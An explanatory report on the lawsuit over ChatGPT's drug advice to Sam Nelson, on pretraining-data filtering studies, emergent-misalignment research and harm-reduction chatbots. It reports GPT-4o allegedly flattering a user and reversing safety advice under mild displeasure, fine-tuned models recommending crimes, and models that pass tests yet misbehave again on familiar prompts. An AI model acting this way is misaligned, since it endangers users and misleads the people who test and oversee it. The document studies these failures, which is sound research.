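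No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to Nelson's death. The decisions so far concern how to organise similar lawsuits. In early 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 earlier suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says the suits all concern GPT-4o and raise common questions of law and fact. These similarities were a reason to coordinate the suits, but coordination doesn't mean the court accepted the families' claims.

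The parents filed their suit in the same San Francisco court three months later, and it is unclear whether the suit is now part of the coordinated cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, describes families still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

Turner-Scott has also testified before Congress. According to a September 2026 summary in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi, she said ChatGPT had assured her son that the combination was safe. The quoted chats don't support a claim that strong. She told CBS News she hadn't known he was asking ChatGPT about drugs, so her account of that day's advice presumably rests on the same chat logs.

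Even a verdict against OpenAI might not settle where the advice came from. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a company can't defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, so jurors could find ChatGPT defective without deciding which stage of training led to the advice. The lawsuit could still produce useful evidence if the court orders OpenAI to hand over internal records. In a copyright case in November 2025, a court ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations.

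### Deaths from combined sedatives

The danger of taking benzodiazepines with opioids was well documented long before GPT-4o. Both slow breathing, as does alcohol. In 2016 the FDA required its strongest warning about the combination on the labels of opioid painkillers and benzodiazepines.

Some of the best evidence comes from American veterans who received opioid painkillers between 2004 and 2009. In *Benzodiazepine prescribing patterns and deaths from drug overdose* (2015), Park, Saitz and colleagues found that 27% of these veterans had also received a benzodiazepine, but about half of the 2,400 fatal overdoses occurred while the veteran had prescriptions for both. After adjustment for other differences, veterans with a current benzodiazepine prescription were almost four times as likely to die of an overdose as those who had never had one. Doctors may prescribe both drugs to people who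 are already at higher risk, so the combination may not account for the whole difference.

There is much less evidence about kratom than about prescription painkillers. In *Unintentional Drug Overdose Deaths with Kratom Detected* (2019), Olsen and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined 27,338 overdose deaths from 2016 and 2017. Post-mortem tests had found kratom in 152 of the people who died. Medical examiners or coroners considered it a cause of death in 91 cases, and it was the only drug detected in seven of those. Fentanyl, a powerful opioid, was listed as a cause in about two-thirds of the 152 deaths, and benzodiazepines in just over a fifth.

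These figures don't give the risk of taking kratom, alone or with Xanax, because nobody counted how many people took it and survived. Some of the 152 would probably have died even without kratom, especially those who had taken fentanyl. The true statement that kratom alone is rarely listed as the cause of death could falsely reassure someone in Nelson's position, because most people who died with kratom in their bodies had also taken something else.

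No study appears to have measured how drug forums describe taking kratom with benzodiazepines or alcohol. Forums may well under-report deaths from these combinations, as they probably did with deaths from loperamide. But members may also warn one another about the danger, since people from r/drugs helped make TripSit's chart, which warns against mixing opioids with benzodiazepines. Researchers could measure what share of posts about kratom and a benzodiazepine call the combination dangerous, then do the same for posts about oxycodone and a benzodiazepine. If kratom's image as a herbal remedy makes people less careful, warnings should be less common in the kratom posts.

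### Why a change between versions points to post-training

Models mostly learn to refuse requests in post-training. When ChatGPT turned Nelson away, it said it couldn't assist and warned that drugs could seriously harm his health, according to Engadget. It didn't say it lacked the information. The older model may have learned as much about drugs as GPT-4o, with post-training keeping most of it out of the answers, so the simplest explanation for the change is that OpenAI altered what it trained its models to refuse.

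Pretraining could still have contributed, because GPT-4o was pretrained separately from its predecessor. OpenAI has not published the pretraining data for either model, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4o learned from more drug forum text. Even if both models had learned from the same text, post-training would explain only why ChatGPT began to answer, and the content of its answers could still have come from forums.

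### Where the dangerous advice could have come from

ChatGPT correctly described the danger of combining sedatives on the day Nelson died. This is evidence against the idea that training on forum accounts by people who survived such combinations had led it to underrate the danger.

Forum text could still have caused a narrower error, in which ChatGPT learned that benzodiazepines are deadly with opioids but didn't learn to treat kratom as an opioid. OpenAI could test this by having the pretrained version of GPT-4o complete sentences about taking Xanax with kratom and Xanax with oxycodone, then comparing the probabilities of endings that describe death. A lower probability for kratom would suggest this error, although text from shops that sell kratom as a harmless supplement could also have caused it.

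The idea of taking Xanax for nausea might have come from medical text. Doctors sometimes give benzodiazepines to cancer patients who feel sick before chemotherapy, but the staff there know what else the patient has taken. A model that repeated such advice to someone who had taken too much kratom would be applying accurate information to the wrong situation, as o4-mini may have done with opioids and ketamine in HRIPBench.

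ChatGPT's tone doesn't reveal much either, since a phrase like "best moves right now" could come from forum text, post-training or Nelson's own messages.

The parents put more weight on ChatGPT's tendency to agree. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to flatter users, and that the model quickly reversed its advice when Nelson showed even mild displeasure. They cite OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the model's behavior after an April 2025 update, and blamed it partly on relying too much on users' short-term feedback. OpenAI withdrew the update about a month before Nelson died, so the admission doesn't directly describe the version he used on his last day. Still, training on users' preferences could have made other versions too agreeable.

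Agreeableness explains ChatGPT's advice well if Nelson asked whether Xanax would help and ChatGPT ended up saying yes. It is a weaker explanation if ChatGPT suggested the drug unprompted, because Nelson had expressed no wish for it to agree with. Even then, the suggestion may have been an attempt to please someone who wanted quick relief.

The length of the conversations could also have mattered. When a model writes a reply, it can use only a limited amount of earlier text, called its context window. The parents allege that OpenAI gave GPT-4o a short window, so that old warnings dropped out while Nelson's drug use came to look normal. This could explain how ChatGPT's caution weakened over a long chat, but it is less convincing for the last day, because the warning about breathing came earlier in the same conversation and may still have been within the window. However, a model can also neglect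 text within its window. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training weaken.

ChatGPT's memory feature kept notes about Nelson between chats. According to the complaint, these included a note that he had a "severe" substance use problem. A doctor who read that in a patient's file would have become more careful, but the parents allege that ChatGPT used the information to tailor its drug advice. They also object to messages such as "I'm here whenever you need to talk", which they believe made its advice feel as if it came from a trusted person. These messages could help explain why Nelson followed the advice, but they don't explain why ChatGPT gave it.

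ChatGPT's alleged failure to recognise an emergency may have had little to do with drugs. The parents cite a test based on 60 medical cases written by clinicians, in which OpenAI's system missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. The missed cases included respiratory failure, the condition closest to Nelson's. Forum text alone would be unlikely to cause a weakness in recognising emergencies of all kinds.

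Post-training is the best-supported explanation for why ChatGPT began to answer Nelson's questions. It may also have made ChatGPT too ready to go along with him, and the long, personalised chats could have made this worse. The evidence that forum text shaped the advice is weaker, because nothing in the published chats ties the advice to a forum and ChatGPT had described the main danger correctly.

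OpenAI could test these explanations by replaying the final conversation on the version of GPT-4o that Nelson used, if it has kept a copy. It could delete the memory notes in one set of replays, cut the earlier messages in another, and replace kratom with oxycodone in a third. Each set would need many runs because small changes in wording can reverse a model's answer, as Giorgi and colleagues found with GPT-4's advice on heroin. If ChatGPT recommended Xanax much less often without the earlier messages, the length of the conversation would be a likely cause. If it recommended Xanax after kratom but not after oxycodone, what it had learned about kratom would be the more likely cause.

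## Filtering, rewriting or keeping harmful text in pretraining

A developer who suspects that drug forums distort a model's advice could change the pretraining text. In three experiments published in 2025, researchers tried this with other kinds of harmful text. They removed pages about biological threats, rewrote and tagged unsafe web pages, and added posts from 4chan. None of the experiments used drug-forum pages, so any lesson for drug advice is an inference.

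### Removing text about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons and couldn't easily relearn it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text from the DCLM corpus.

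The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents about the subject. Nearly 92% of the pretraining documents passed this stage. A small classifier then sorted the rest into worrying documents and ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

In the main pretraining stage, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the documents. They compared both methods in a final stage of 50 billion tokens. The blocklist alone removed 9.4% of the documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0%.

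The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related knowledge, but about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text. The models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred.

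The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered well when the abstract came with the question. This weakens filtering as a defence against weapons, but it would be useful for drug advice, because a model that had never read a drug forum could still answer from a reliable page.

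### Rewriting and tagging unsafe pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the information in unsafe pages while changing how it was presented. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, mainly on educational web pages that they had scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Another language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 as podcast scripts, textbook chapters or conversations between a parent and child, with explanations of why the subject was sensitive. The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refused a harmful request, and turned those dialogues into articles about ethics.

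They also inserted a special tag at random points in unsafe text. When the finished model wrote an answer, software could estimate how likely each possible continuation was to lead to the tag and discard the riskiest half.

Maini and colleagues tested whether the effects lasted by fine-tuning the models on school maths problems and then counting how often each model complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on such problems can weaken a model's safety training even though the problems are harmless.

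| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with | Average on nine standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusal dialogues also added | 25.1% | not reported |
| Ethics articles also added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Tags also added | about 8% | not reported |

Removing the unsafe pages without replacing them made the model more likely to comply. Maini and colleagues think it was trained on too little unsafe text to learn how to respond to it. The timing of the tags also affected compliance, and a model trained with them only during fine-tuning complied with about 30% of the requests. Other abilities declined only slightly on average, although the score on maths problems fell from 7.0% to 4.7% once the refusals and ethics articles were added to the training data.

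The scoring guide would treat drug posts inconsistently. Mild medical advice without a professional's endorsement scores 2, so the model would rewrite a short reassuring post. Detailed medical advice that could lead to harm scores 4, so a longer post would become a refusal. A model trained on that refusal wouldn't learn from it which drug combinations are deadly.

Rewriting can also lose details. One original page was about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the excerpt Maini and colleagues print from the rewrite, a child asks about a postcard "from a long time ago", and neither the city nor the year appears. A drug page rewritten this way might warn that mixing drugs is dangerous without naming the drugs.

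### Keeping some toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model needs to be trained on toxic text to avoid producing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens from the filtered web corpus C4, plus enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the mix.

Before any correction, more 4chan text made the models more toxic. On prompts from the Toxigen test, the model trained only on C4 scored 41.4 out of 100 for toxicity, and the model with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5. The researchers then used steering, which finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and counteracts it while the model writes. Weak steering lowered the C4 model's score to 36.3 and the 4chan model's to 16.3. The benefit was greatest at about 10% 4chan text and shrank with more.

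Training the models on pairs of better and worse answers, a more common method, also worked better after exposure to 4chan, leaving the C4 model at 38.9 and the 10% model at 27.5. The difference was much smaller with ordinary fine-tuning on good examples (39.3 and 37.6).

Steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and strong steering harmed the 4chan model more than the C4 model. With medium steering for the 4chan model and strong steering for the C4 model, the two predicted ordinary text about equally well. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on a second set of prompts (14.3 against 13.3). This supports keeping some toxic text if a developer plans to correct for it, but it is one result from small models.

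### Facts and habits

Filtering worked for O'Brien and colleagues but backfired for Maini and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the teams were trying to remove different things. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so a model trained without them can't easily work it out. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are general behaviours, which a model can pick up from almost any text. A model may also need examples of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly suggests that filtering works better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

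Drug posts can teach a model both false claims and habits of tone. Deleting posts that falsely claim a particular pair of drugs is safe to combine could stop a model from learning that claim. But a model could learn the breezy confidence of "you'll be fine" equally well from forums about car repair, so deleting drug posts might not prevent that habit.

Li and colleagues' result is also hard to apply to reassurance. Toxic text is usually recognizable by its wording, but a reassuring post about a deadly combination can read exactly like one about a harmless combination. Steering a model against reassurance would probably make it more cautious about both, and most models in HRIPBench already overstated the risks.

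### Models trained without medical text

Rathi and Radford (2026) came closer to drug advice in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical text, including text about treatments and pharmaceuticals, from a corpus of educational web pages and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, not to improve health advice.

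One study compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing whole documents was wasteful, because only about half the text in the documents flagged by the classifier was medical. Removing only the words and phrases was also more effective. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the figure was about one thirtieth.

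The filtered models still answered health questions, often badly. One wrote fluently that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. On common consumer questions, the models trained without medical words and phrases were at most a tenth as likely to answer correctly. A developer who removed everything about drugs, including the pharmacology, could therefore get a model that gives made-up answers about them.

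Rathi and Radford could train such a model to refuse instead. After refusal training, the model trained without medical words and phrases refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. But in a test on small models, filtering made it harder to tell neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. A model trained without drug text might likewise recognise that a question is about drugs but not whether the combination is deadly. It could then refuse questions about both deadly and non-deadly combinations, or get both wrong.

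In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) later made filtered knowledge harder to restore. They filtered out medical text and also repeatedly trained a one-billion-parameter model to predict such text less well. Bringing this model up to the level of an unfiltered one took over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as it did for a model that had only been filtered. This resistance is the goal for information about weapons, but it would be a drawback for information about drugs, because it would also make it harder for a health service to teach the model correct information.

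### One post and four treatments

Suppose someone writes on an open forum, "Took oxycodone with Xanax last night and was fine. It's safe if you know your limits," and another member replies that a friend stopped breathing on the same mixture. The first poster may have been fine, but knowing your limits doesn't make the mixture safe, because both drugs slow breathing. A developer could delete the thread, attach evidence about deaths, label the post as one survivor's account, or add text from coroners and poison centres to balance it.

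Deleting the thread removes the false claim, but also the reply about the friend. The model would lose little for this pair of drugs, since official warnings cover the danger. For a less familiar combination, though, such a reply may be the only warning, as the reports on lithium and LSD once were. Removing only the false claim would be better, but Rathi and Radford's classifier sorts text by subject, so it would treat the claim and the warning alike.

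Deletion can't supply deaths that nobody posted. If a corpus has *S* accounts by survivors and *D* accounts of deaths, and a filter removes the same fraction *f* of each, the odds of death in the remaining accounts are

(1 − *f*)*D* / (1 − *f*)*S* = *D* / *S*

which is what they were before. In the earlier invented example, a million episodes of drug use caused 1,000 deaths but produced 19,980 survivors' accounts and one account of a death. Deleting half the accounts at random would leave the expected proportions unchanged, with an even chance of losing the only death. A developer could correct the ratio by deleting 95% of the survivors' accounts and keeping the death, but would have to know the true death rate to choose that percentage. If *D* is zero, deletion can't raise it. Deleting every account would at least remove the misleading ratio, and the model would then depend on whatever medical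 text existed.

**Attaching evidence** would mean adding a note to the post, such as "Both drugs slow breathing. People have died after taking them together, and they could not post here." The note contradicts the false claim, mentions the missing deaths and leaves the friend's story in place. Finding the evidence is difficult. Maini and colleagues' rewriting model had only the page and its earlier training to draw on, so any dangers it added would have come from that training or been made up. A developer could look up each combination in a reviewed source instead, but the notes would then have the same gaps as the source.

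**Labelling** takes less work, because a program can detect a first-person account without assessing whether the drug combination is dangerous. It keeps the useful warnings, but a label that trains a model to give forum accounts less weight could also reduce the weight it gives the friend's story. Like a label that names the website, it does not add reports of deaths to the training data.

A warning that comes after training may have little effect. In *Believe It or Not*, telling models that their fine-tuning had included something false only slightly reduced their belief in it. With a label, the model sees the warning while it is learning the claim. But labels that name a page's source can also cause problems. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that, in experiments with artificial languages, models trained with such labels were worse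 at working out what kind of text they were reading when the prompt was short, as questions about mixing drugs often are.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) report more encouraging results in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They put a special token before hazardous sentences about biology, then fine-tuned models to give the hazardous answer when the token was present and to refuse when it was absent. On tests of biology and general knowledge, their main 14-billion-parameter model scored 74%, compared with 80% before this training and 48% for a version trained only to refuse. Its accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 79% to 18%. Models that retained more of the hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions.

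For drug advice, a developer could mark survivors' accounts in a similar way, then train the model to give the evidence about deaths when the mark is absent. Nobody appears to have tried this. Lee and colleagues trained their models to refuse, but the right answer about oxycodone and Xanax is a clear warning, so the developer would need different training examples.

**Balancing** leaves the post alone and adds records of deaths. The number of records that would make the proportion of deaths in the corpus match the true risk *p* is

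*pS* / (1 − *p*) − *D*

In the invented example, this is 20 − 1 = 19. If the developer added a coroner's report for all 1,000 deaths, deaths would make up nearly 5% of the accounts, almost 50 times the true rate. Like the FDA's reports on loperamide, records from coroners and poison centres leave out most people who came to no harm.

Nineteen reports might also be too few for a model to learn from. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that how much a model learns from a source can change abruptly when the source's share of the training mix crosses a threshold, and that this threshold depends on the model's size. The number of reports that gives the right proportion could therefore be too small to have any effect. A developer might do better to add text that directly states the estimated death rate and explains how researchers calculated it.

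*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) mixed artificial documents into the pretraining data to improve a model's behaviour and found only a marginal effect on its general ability. O'Brien and colleagues also added false documents about biological threats to confuse their filtered models, but this often increased the models' scores on the threat tests.

| Treatment | Wrong statements | Missing deaths | Useful warnings |
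|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the thread | Removed, though copies may remain elsewhere | Still missing | Lost |
| Attach mortality evidence | Contradicted where evidence exists | Mentioned if someone recorded them | Kept |
| Label as a survivor's account | Kept, perhaps with less influence | Still missing | Kept, but perhaps discounted |
| Add coroner and poison-centre text | Kept alongside opposing text | Added if recorded, perhaps in the wrong proportion | Kept |

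Attaching evidence looks best for well-documented combinations such as oxycodone and Xanax. For new drugs there may be no evidence to attach, so a label is probably the most a developer can add without losing the early warnings. Researchers could test these predictions by including versions with labels, notes and coroners' reports in the drug forum experiment that no one has yet run.

### What leading developers say they filter

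Rathi and Radford report that most leading AI companies use at least basic filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They also cite Anthropic researchers who tested filters for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no leading developer had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the results.

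The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, filtering out sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and deleting or masking sensitive personal information. Beam's developers say future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, but they don't say which ones. None of these accounts mentions drug forums, and a filter for weapons or personal data would leave most posts about mixing drugs in place.

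Some developers may come to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models trained for long enough tolerate low-quality text and even benefit from it. The paper makes an exception for false text that looks identical to high-quality text, but reports finding little of it in Common Crawl. A well-written post that wrongly describes a drug combination as safe would fit this exception, and even a few such posts could matter for an obscure pair of drugs.

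## Fine-tuning on health advice and answering from vetted pages

A drug service can't change the pretraining data of a model it rents or downloads, but it can fine-tune the model on the service's own answers or use retrieval so that the model answers from chosen pages. In 2025 researchers found that fine-tuning a model on a few thousand pieces of bad advice about one subject could make it give harmful answers on many others, and that fine-tuning it on far fewer good examples could reverse most of the damage.

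### How bad advice spread to other subjects

Betley and colleagues first described this effect, called emergent misalignment, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that bad advice also causes it. The team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then tested them with 44 questions on other matters, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

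The copies trained on wrong answers often recommended illegal or malicious acts, unlike the copies trained on correct answers. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks for quick ways to make money, and a copy trained on bad car advice lists robbing a bank first. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonish ones. With health advice, misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the answers were wrong.

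In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found that small changes had a large effect. According to the OpenAI team's summary, models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical advice and found misalignment rates of 21% to 35%. The rates were below 0.5% after training on good medical advice.

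To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into patterns called features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They named the strongest one the "toxic persona" because it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

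The team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits. Fine-tuning can also weaken useful features, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating some of them brought misaligned models back towards normal. In one of the models that Vetter and colleagues trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%.

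The OpenAI team took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After only about 120 examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.5%. But the copy repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

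Later studies give reasons to doubt such quick repairs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the almost immediate recovery in its experiments came largely from differences in answer length. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after fine-tuning on good data, a model could pass standard tests but misbehave again when the prompt resembled its bad training data. A drug service that tested its model only with clinically worded questions might miss a fault that returns when someone writes like a forum member.

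### What this suggests about forum tone

These experiments make it more plausible that a model learns a forum's tone as part of a character. In pretraining, it might learn to imitate a confident, experienced drug user who has survived many risks. A few breezy answers in its fine-tuning data could then bring out that character on every drug question. Of OpenAI's ten features, the one closest to a poster who says "you'll be fine" responds to understatement, such as a story that plays down something serious. It tended to become active in copies trained on subtly wrong advice.

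But fine-tuning on human writing has produced little misalignment. When the OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on people's wrong maths answers and insecure code, under 1% of its answers were misaligned as long as it remained coherent. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found mostly blogs, opinion posts and descriptions of fictional villains. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of these documents produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, and the answers remained mostly coherent.

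The experiments don't show that forums make models reckless, because people write forum posts, most of them sincere, and models usually train on them during pretraining. The experiments also measured malice and lawbreaking, whereas a falsely reassuring answer about combining two drugs can be well meant. Researchers could run a closer test by looking for a feature that responds to reassurance on drug forums, strengthening it, and checking whether the model then rates deadly combinations as safer.

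Some developers convert human posts into AI-written questions and answers, as Olmo 3's did with Reddit posts. Vetter and colleagues' result suggests that this could make a post's attitude easier for an assistant to adopt. But they deliberately chose sinister documents, so the result may not apply to ordinary posts.

### Correcting bad answers

A service that finds bad advice in its fine-tuning data could delete it or correct it. Epifano (2026) compared the two options in *Correct, Don't Delete*. He first fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary chats, after which it gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. He then repeated the training with some of the bad answers deleted, and again with the same ones replaced by correct answers to the same questions.

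| Share of bad answers changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Epifano trained each version only three times, so the difference in the first row could be due to chance. The differences in the other two rows are clearer. On new medical questions, models also scored 12.9 points higher (out of 100) when a quarter of the bad answers were corrected rather than deleted. Deleting a bad answer doesn't show the model what a good one looks like.

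Corrections also worked after the bad training. A short round of further training on 1,712 corrected answers reduced misalignment from 28.5% to 2.4%, while the same number of ordinary chats reduced it to 14.9%. Correct answers to different medical questions worked as well as corrected answers to the original questions. But the repaired model's medical answers were still more than ten points worse than before any fine-tuning.

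In another version, Epifano added careful answers about subjects such as bicycles and home improvement, which made the model less misaligned but didn't noticeably improve its medical answers. A service could therefore make a model sound responsible with almost any good examples, but would need correct answers about drugs to improve its drug advice. Medical exams wouldn't reliably show whether a model's advice had improved, because the versions Epifano trained all scored within one point of the original model on the exams, although the quality of their medical answers varied by more than 50 points.

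### What good examples would teach

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model on checked answers about recreational drugs and then counted its dangerous errors. But the failures in forums and models show what the fine-tuning examples should cover, starting with how dangerous a drug combination is.

A model's estimates are calibrated if, among the drug pairs it considers 80% likely to be dangerous, about 80% really are. Calibration alone doesn't settle when to warn, because missing a deadly combination is much worse than a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that a combination is dangerous, a warning is worth giving when

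*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the model should warn whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. But warnings given near that threshold would be false alarms about 19 times out of 20. The wording should therefore vary with the risk, from "this may be unpleasant" to "people have died from this, even at doses they were used to".

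Fine-tuning should also include examples where the correct answer is that the risk is unknown. If a user asks about combining a familiar drug with a new one known only from forum posts, a good answer would explain that the posts come from survivors and can't show that the combination is safe. The examples would need to include some well-studied combinations too, or the model might learn to answer "unknown" every time.

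If someone has slow or shallow breathing, can't be woken or has blue lips, the model should begin its answer by telling the reader to call an ambulance, whatever came earlier in the conversation. Some fine-tuning examples should introduce these signs late in a long, friendly chat, when safeguards may have weakened. The examples should also cover a friend who seems to be asleep after taking sedatives.

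False reassurance is harder to train out because the same reassuring sentence may be true in another setting. Pairs of training examples that differ in one detail could help, such as two users considering MDMA, one on sertraline and the other on moclobemide. Neither answer would call the combination safe, but only the moclobemide answer would warn that the combination has killed people. In other examples, a user could say they have taken a mixture many times without harm, and the answer would explain that this doesn't make the next time safe.

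Pharmacists should check the facts in these examples separately from the tone. A developer who trained a model on overall ratings like those in the study by Giorgi and colleagues could reward warmth and thoroughness while leaving dangerous errors in place.

### Refusing or answering

A blanket refusal avoids giving dangerous advice and is easy to test. Harm reduction advocates object that the person still has the question, may still have the drugs, and may turn to a forum thread or a friend who knows less than the model. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (2026) reports that harm reduction organisations see people asking AI because they feel too stigmatised to ask a clinician. If a chatbot also refuses to answer, they may not ask anyone else.

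The opposing argument is that a detailed, friendly answer can sound like approval. According to Filter, ChatGPT once told Sam Nelson, "Hell yes, let's go full trippy mode." Even a serious answer can have this effect, because a list of precautions suggests that anyone who follows them will be safe. The Petrie-Flom Center also reports that poison centres and emergency departments have seen patients who acted on chatbots' advice about drug interactions. These cases show that people act on the advice, but nobody can count the people who avoided hospital because of a good answer.

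Supporters of engagement can point to research on needle exchanges, which has generally found that they don't increase drug use. This is useful evidence against the idea that any practical help encourages people to take drugs. But staff at a needle exchange can see when a visitor is struggling to breathe, which a language model can't do from text. A model is also available all night to discuss what to take next, and a needle exchange isn't.

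In Drink and Drugs News' *Screen time*, Drugbot's makers tell a story that illustrates both arguments, perhaps unintentionally. A concertgoer called Alice has taken cocaine and asks the bot whether to take an MDMA pill as well. The bot says the safest option is not to, then suggests ways to reduce the risk. Alice takes part of the pill and ignores some of the advice. A supporter could say that she took less than she would have otherwise, and a critic could say that she treated the precautions as permission. The story seems to be invented, so it can't show who is right.

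Nobody appears to have measured where people go after a chatbot refuses to answer, or whether they come to more harm. Until someone does, the stronger case is for refusing some requests and answering others. A model can decline to help someone get higher and still warn them that a drug combination could stop their breathing. Brenda Curtis, the senior author of the study by Giorgi and colleagues, told Filter that AI could help with information and referrals but should not independently guide detox or recommend medication. Lana Durjava, of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs, wanted humans to monitor the replies and people who use drugs to help design the systems.

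### AI companies' rules

Much of the public evidence about AI companies' rules on drug questions is second-hand, including the account of OpenAI's Model Spec in the Nelson lawsuit. When Filter's reporter asked ChatGPT about its limits, it replied that it was designed to avoid instructions that facilitate harm, including "personalized drug dosing or optimization". This reply is weak evidence of OpenAI's policy because a model can describe its own rules incorrectly. ChatGPT also acknowledged that people had manipulated language models into giving unsafe answers.

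Chatbots' behavior is better documented. The Petrie-Flom Center found in April 2026 that they increasingly give substantive guidance on mixing drugs, managing withdrawal and reducing the risk of overdose. OpenAI's stated aims and the complaint's account of its rules are consistent with giving such safety information while declining some requests. Neither shows exactly which requests the company declines, or whether Google and Anthropic decline the same ones.

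### dib, the Australian bot

The Alcohol and Drug Foundation, an Australian charity, opened its chatbot dib to the public in 2025. According to Infoxchange's *Case study* (2025), dib retrieves text only from the foundation's website. The language model rephrases these passages to suit the conversation. A clinical advisory group helped decide where general information ends and medical advice begins, according to Healthdirect's *Harnessing AI to help search for drug and alcohol information*.

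This design keeps forum posts out of the passages that dib receives, but it doesn't remove their influence on the underlying model's weights. If the website doesn't cover a drug combination, the model must report the gap, or it may fill it with something from pretraining. A model may also fail to follow the right page when it has it, which could explain some of the errors that Wang and colleagues found with retrieval. The foundation uses people's questions to find gaps in its website, so the pages should improve over time.

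Before the launch, the foundation compared dib's responses with its own experts' judgement, according to the Australian Government's *Helping people access drug and alcohol information safely*. A separate system now checks for signs of a crisis and provides links to emergency services. Staff review every alert. They also review a random sample of conversations, which can reveal emergencies the system missed.

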